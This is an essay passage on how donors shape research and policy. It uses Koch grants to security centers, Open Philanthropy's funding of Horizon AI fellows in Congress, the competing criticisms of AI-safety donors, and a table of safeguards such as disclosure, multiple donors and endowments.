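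The Koch foundations' grants show how a funder can support a view by choosing people who already hold it. Between 2015 and 2019 the foundations spent about $25 million on university centers for international security, including those at Notre Dame, Tufts and Texas A&M. Charles Koch had argued since 1978 that war is the main cause of big government, and many of the scholars he supported already opposed American military interventions. There is little sign that his money changed their views, but it funded more professors who held those views and more seminars that discussed them.

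Cornell and Harvard responded in opposite ways to money from the Charles Koch Foundation. The foundation offered to support Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor who had studied the cost of American wars, and she proposed asking it for a grant to Cornell's peace institute. Reppy objected strongly. She cited the rule of the program's founder, Franklin Long, who would take money from a fortune made by harming society only after the person who made it had died. Both Koch brothers were alive, and their companies were still in the oil business. Committee members also worried about the foundation's reputation for attaching political conditions, and they turned the idea down.

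Harvard and MIT accepted $3.7 million from Koch in 2017. Steven Miller, who directs Harvard's security program, argued that the money would otherwise go to less competent or less scrupulous scholars. That argument would justify accepting almost any gift. Long's rule is also imperfect, because a foundation whose founder has died still has staff who choose the grants, but it excludes donors whose companies could profit from the research.

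Some grantees have contradicted their funders. The political scientist Jason Lyall used a Pentagon grant to study airstrikes in Afghanistan and found that insurgents attacked more often and killed more people near places that had been bombed. When he presented this to senior audiences, some listeners were delighted because the attacks were predictable enough to help the Air Force choose targets. They offered him more recent data if he would do the analysis for them, but he declined. The Pentagon hadn't controlled his answer, but it had wanted the question studied, and some of its people saw a use for the result that he hadn't intended.

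Joshua Lederberg of Stanford, who criticized arms control in his report to Ford, was similarly free. Both men had university posts. Think tank analysts often depend on the next grant for their salaries, so they take a greater risk when they write similar criticism. That may be why so many of them told Egeland and Pelopidas that they hold back.

### The Horizon fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows whom the Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarizes the report for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. The three senators working most closely with Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, on AI legislation each had a fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed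 licensing AI developers, had one who came directly from OpenAI.

Politico's sources feared that the fellows would focus Congress on distant catastrophes instead of rules that would restrict the companies now. Many of them also saw a conflict of interest in Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, argued that licensing would entrench a few large firms in Open Philanthropy's network, according to The New American, a conservative magazine. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

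Lazzaro called the influence covert, but Open Philanthropy had advertised the program under its own name. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* lists a grant of $2,869,940 for the first group of fellows, with part of the money going to the organizations that hosted them. A citizen who wrote to one of those senators probably wouldn't have known about the fellow, but a reporter could easily find the grant.

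Open Philanthropy's reply was also only partly right. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, said Horizon was separate and that its staff had started the fellowship as consultants until they could set up their own organization. But in *Technology Policy Fellowship*, Open Philanthropy itself invites applications and promises training and help finding a host. So Open Philanthropy chose the program's subjects, even if Horizon's staff did the work.

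Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied more fully in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said that the funder had been hands-off, that Horizon takes no policy positions, and that it refuses donors who want to use the fellowship to obtain specific policies. One fellow had helped run the government's free Covid test program, and others worked on subjects like checking AI tools for fairness. Binghamton University says that fellows choose which hosts to approach and that the host directs their work.

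These arrangements make direct instructions from Open Philanthropy unlikely, but they don't prevent filtering. Horizon selects its fellows from a very large pool, and its first funder decided that AI and biotechnology were the subjects that mattered. Horizon's rule on donors wouldn't have excluded Open Philanthropy, because Open Philanthropy's staff often couldn't say which AI policies they wanted.

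Nobody seems to have shown that a fellow changed a bill. The senators who took one were probably already interested in the issue, as with MacArthur's nuclear fellows. Events have mostly gone against the prediction that the network would protect the companies. Congress never passed a licensing law, and the political arm of an Open Philanthropy grantee co-sponsored California's SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed.

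Stretton's charge fits another program better. Politico reported that December that companies including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were helping pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Those companies had a direct financial interest in AI laws, while Open Philanthropy's main donors had a smaller one through their early investment in Anthropic. The money for Horizon's first fellows was also small next to the nearly $69 million that five large technology companies spent on federal lobbying in 2022, though a senator probably listens more to someone in the office than to a lobbyist.

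RAND, a think tank that also received money from Open Philanthropy, is a stronger case of influence on policy. Its president, Jason Matheny, had been CSET's first director and had once sat on Horizon's advisory board. In October 2023 he told colleagues that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and a forthcoming White House action on AI. That shows officials using the work of experts whom Open Philanthropy supported, but not that the funding changed what those experts recommended.

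### Opposite charges since 2025

Since 2025 the same donors have faced contradictory accusations. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. Officials have also attacked the donors' ties to effective altruism, and pressure from industry has included Leading the Future's campaigns and OpenAI's subpoenas.

Critics on the left say the donors help the industry. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that predictions of doom advertise the technology's power, much as promises of utopia do, and distract people from existing harms. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, wrote in 2023 that many institutions in effective altruism didn't want to fund public advocacy for a pause because they could lose influence with AI companies.

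The donors can't be both crippling the industry and serving it as a whole, though rules that hurt most developers could still help Anthropic. Anthropic has endorsed laws that bind it too, which weakens Sacks's charge. The left's charge is hard to test, since attention to one danger doesn't necessarily reduce attention to another. By 2026 voters were angry about data centers and jobs despite years of warnings about catastrophe.

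Elmore's complaint about filtering is the most plausible of these. Coefficient Giving's caution about funding conservative groups shows that its main donors' preferences rule out funding some opinions. That doesn't mean the people it funds have changed their views to please it. Many of them worried about AI before there was much money for it. A fair test would compare how people's writing changed after their first grant with how similar people's writing changed without one. Justin Farrell did something close to this for climate groups, and there is enough published writing on AI policy to repeat it.

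### Safeguards

| Safeguard | What it limits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Naming donors | Hidden conditions | Readers have to notice |
| Publishing each grant's size and purpose | Hidden conditions | Doesn't show which proposals the funder rejected |
| Several donors | Self-censorship | Fails if the donors agree |
| Core support | Funders choosing the questions | The funder can still end it |
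| Endowment | Self-censorship | Expensive, and the first donor chooses the first people |
| Refusing interested donors | Conditions and self-censorship | Leaves few donors |

Disclosure is the easiest of these, and Egeland and Pelopidas call it the first step. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favors military restraint, runs a public database of think tank funding and asks journalists to report their sources' conflicts of interest. It counts $35 million from defense companies over five years and $110 million from foreign governments. It also counts about $1.5 billion from the US government, but $1.4 billion of that went to RAND, which does research for the government, according to Quincy's *Big Ideas and Big Money*. These totals leave out foundations, although the Koch foundations and George Soros's foundation paid to start Quincy.

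Disclosure can also make funders follow one another. Michael Hartmann, who worked at the conservative Bradley Foundation for almost 20 years, told Quincy's panel that the foundation asked applicants who else supported them. Another foundation's name mostly reassured the staff, though an unexpected one could make them wary. He thinks readers deserve the same information and should treat it as relevant but not decisive.

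As Horizon's records show, a list of donors may reveal little. Charities that pass on their clients' money account for 58 percent of the grants that Grantable found, so outsiders can't tell whether Horizon has the wide range of donors it says it needs. Horizon could settle this by asking its larger donors for permission to name them.

Having several donors should make it easier to offend one of them. At the Quincy panel, Estefanía Terán Valdez of On Think Tanks, a research and consulting group, presented a survey of 297 think tanks in 95 countries. Most got no more than 30 percent of their money from any one donor, but a fifth got 80 percent or more from a single source. She argued that how money is given matters more than who gives it, because short project grants leave an organization no time to work on its own ideas. That is plausible, but think tanks have a reason to play down the influence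 of those who pay them. Having several donors also offers less protection when the donors share an interest, as many donors to the 45 nuclear think tanks did in keeping nuclear weapons.

An endowment frees an institution from having to please a funder next year, but it doesn't determine whether the institution will refuse money. Harvard's center was far richer than Cornell's program, but Harvard took Koch's money. At Cornell, Reppy's objection and Long's old rule mattered more than the size of the endowment.

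Pelopidas's program refuses money from weapons makers, from the defense ministries of nuclear-armed states, and from advocates of disarmament. It can do so because the European Research Council pays for its work. Most of that money comes from governments that belong to NATO and rely on nuclear deterrence, so his program might also fail the test he applied to think tanks. It is probably still independent, because panels of scholars, not defense officials, choose the council's grants.

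AI donors could copy that arrangement by putting money into a fund and letting a panel they don't appoint choose the grantees. The panel would need some members who think the donors are wrong about AI, or it would filter applicants much as the donors do.
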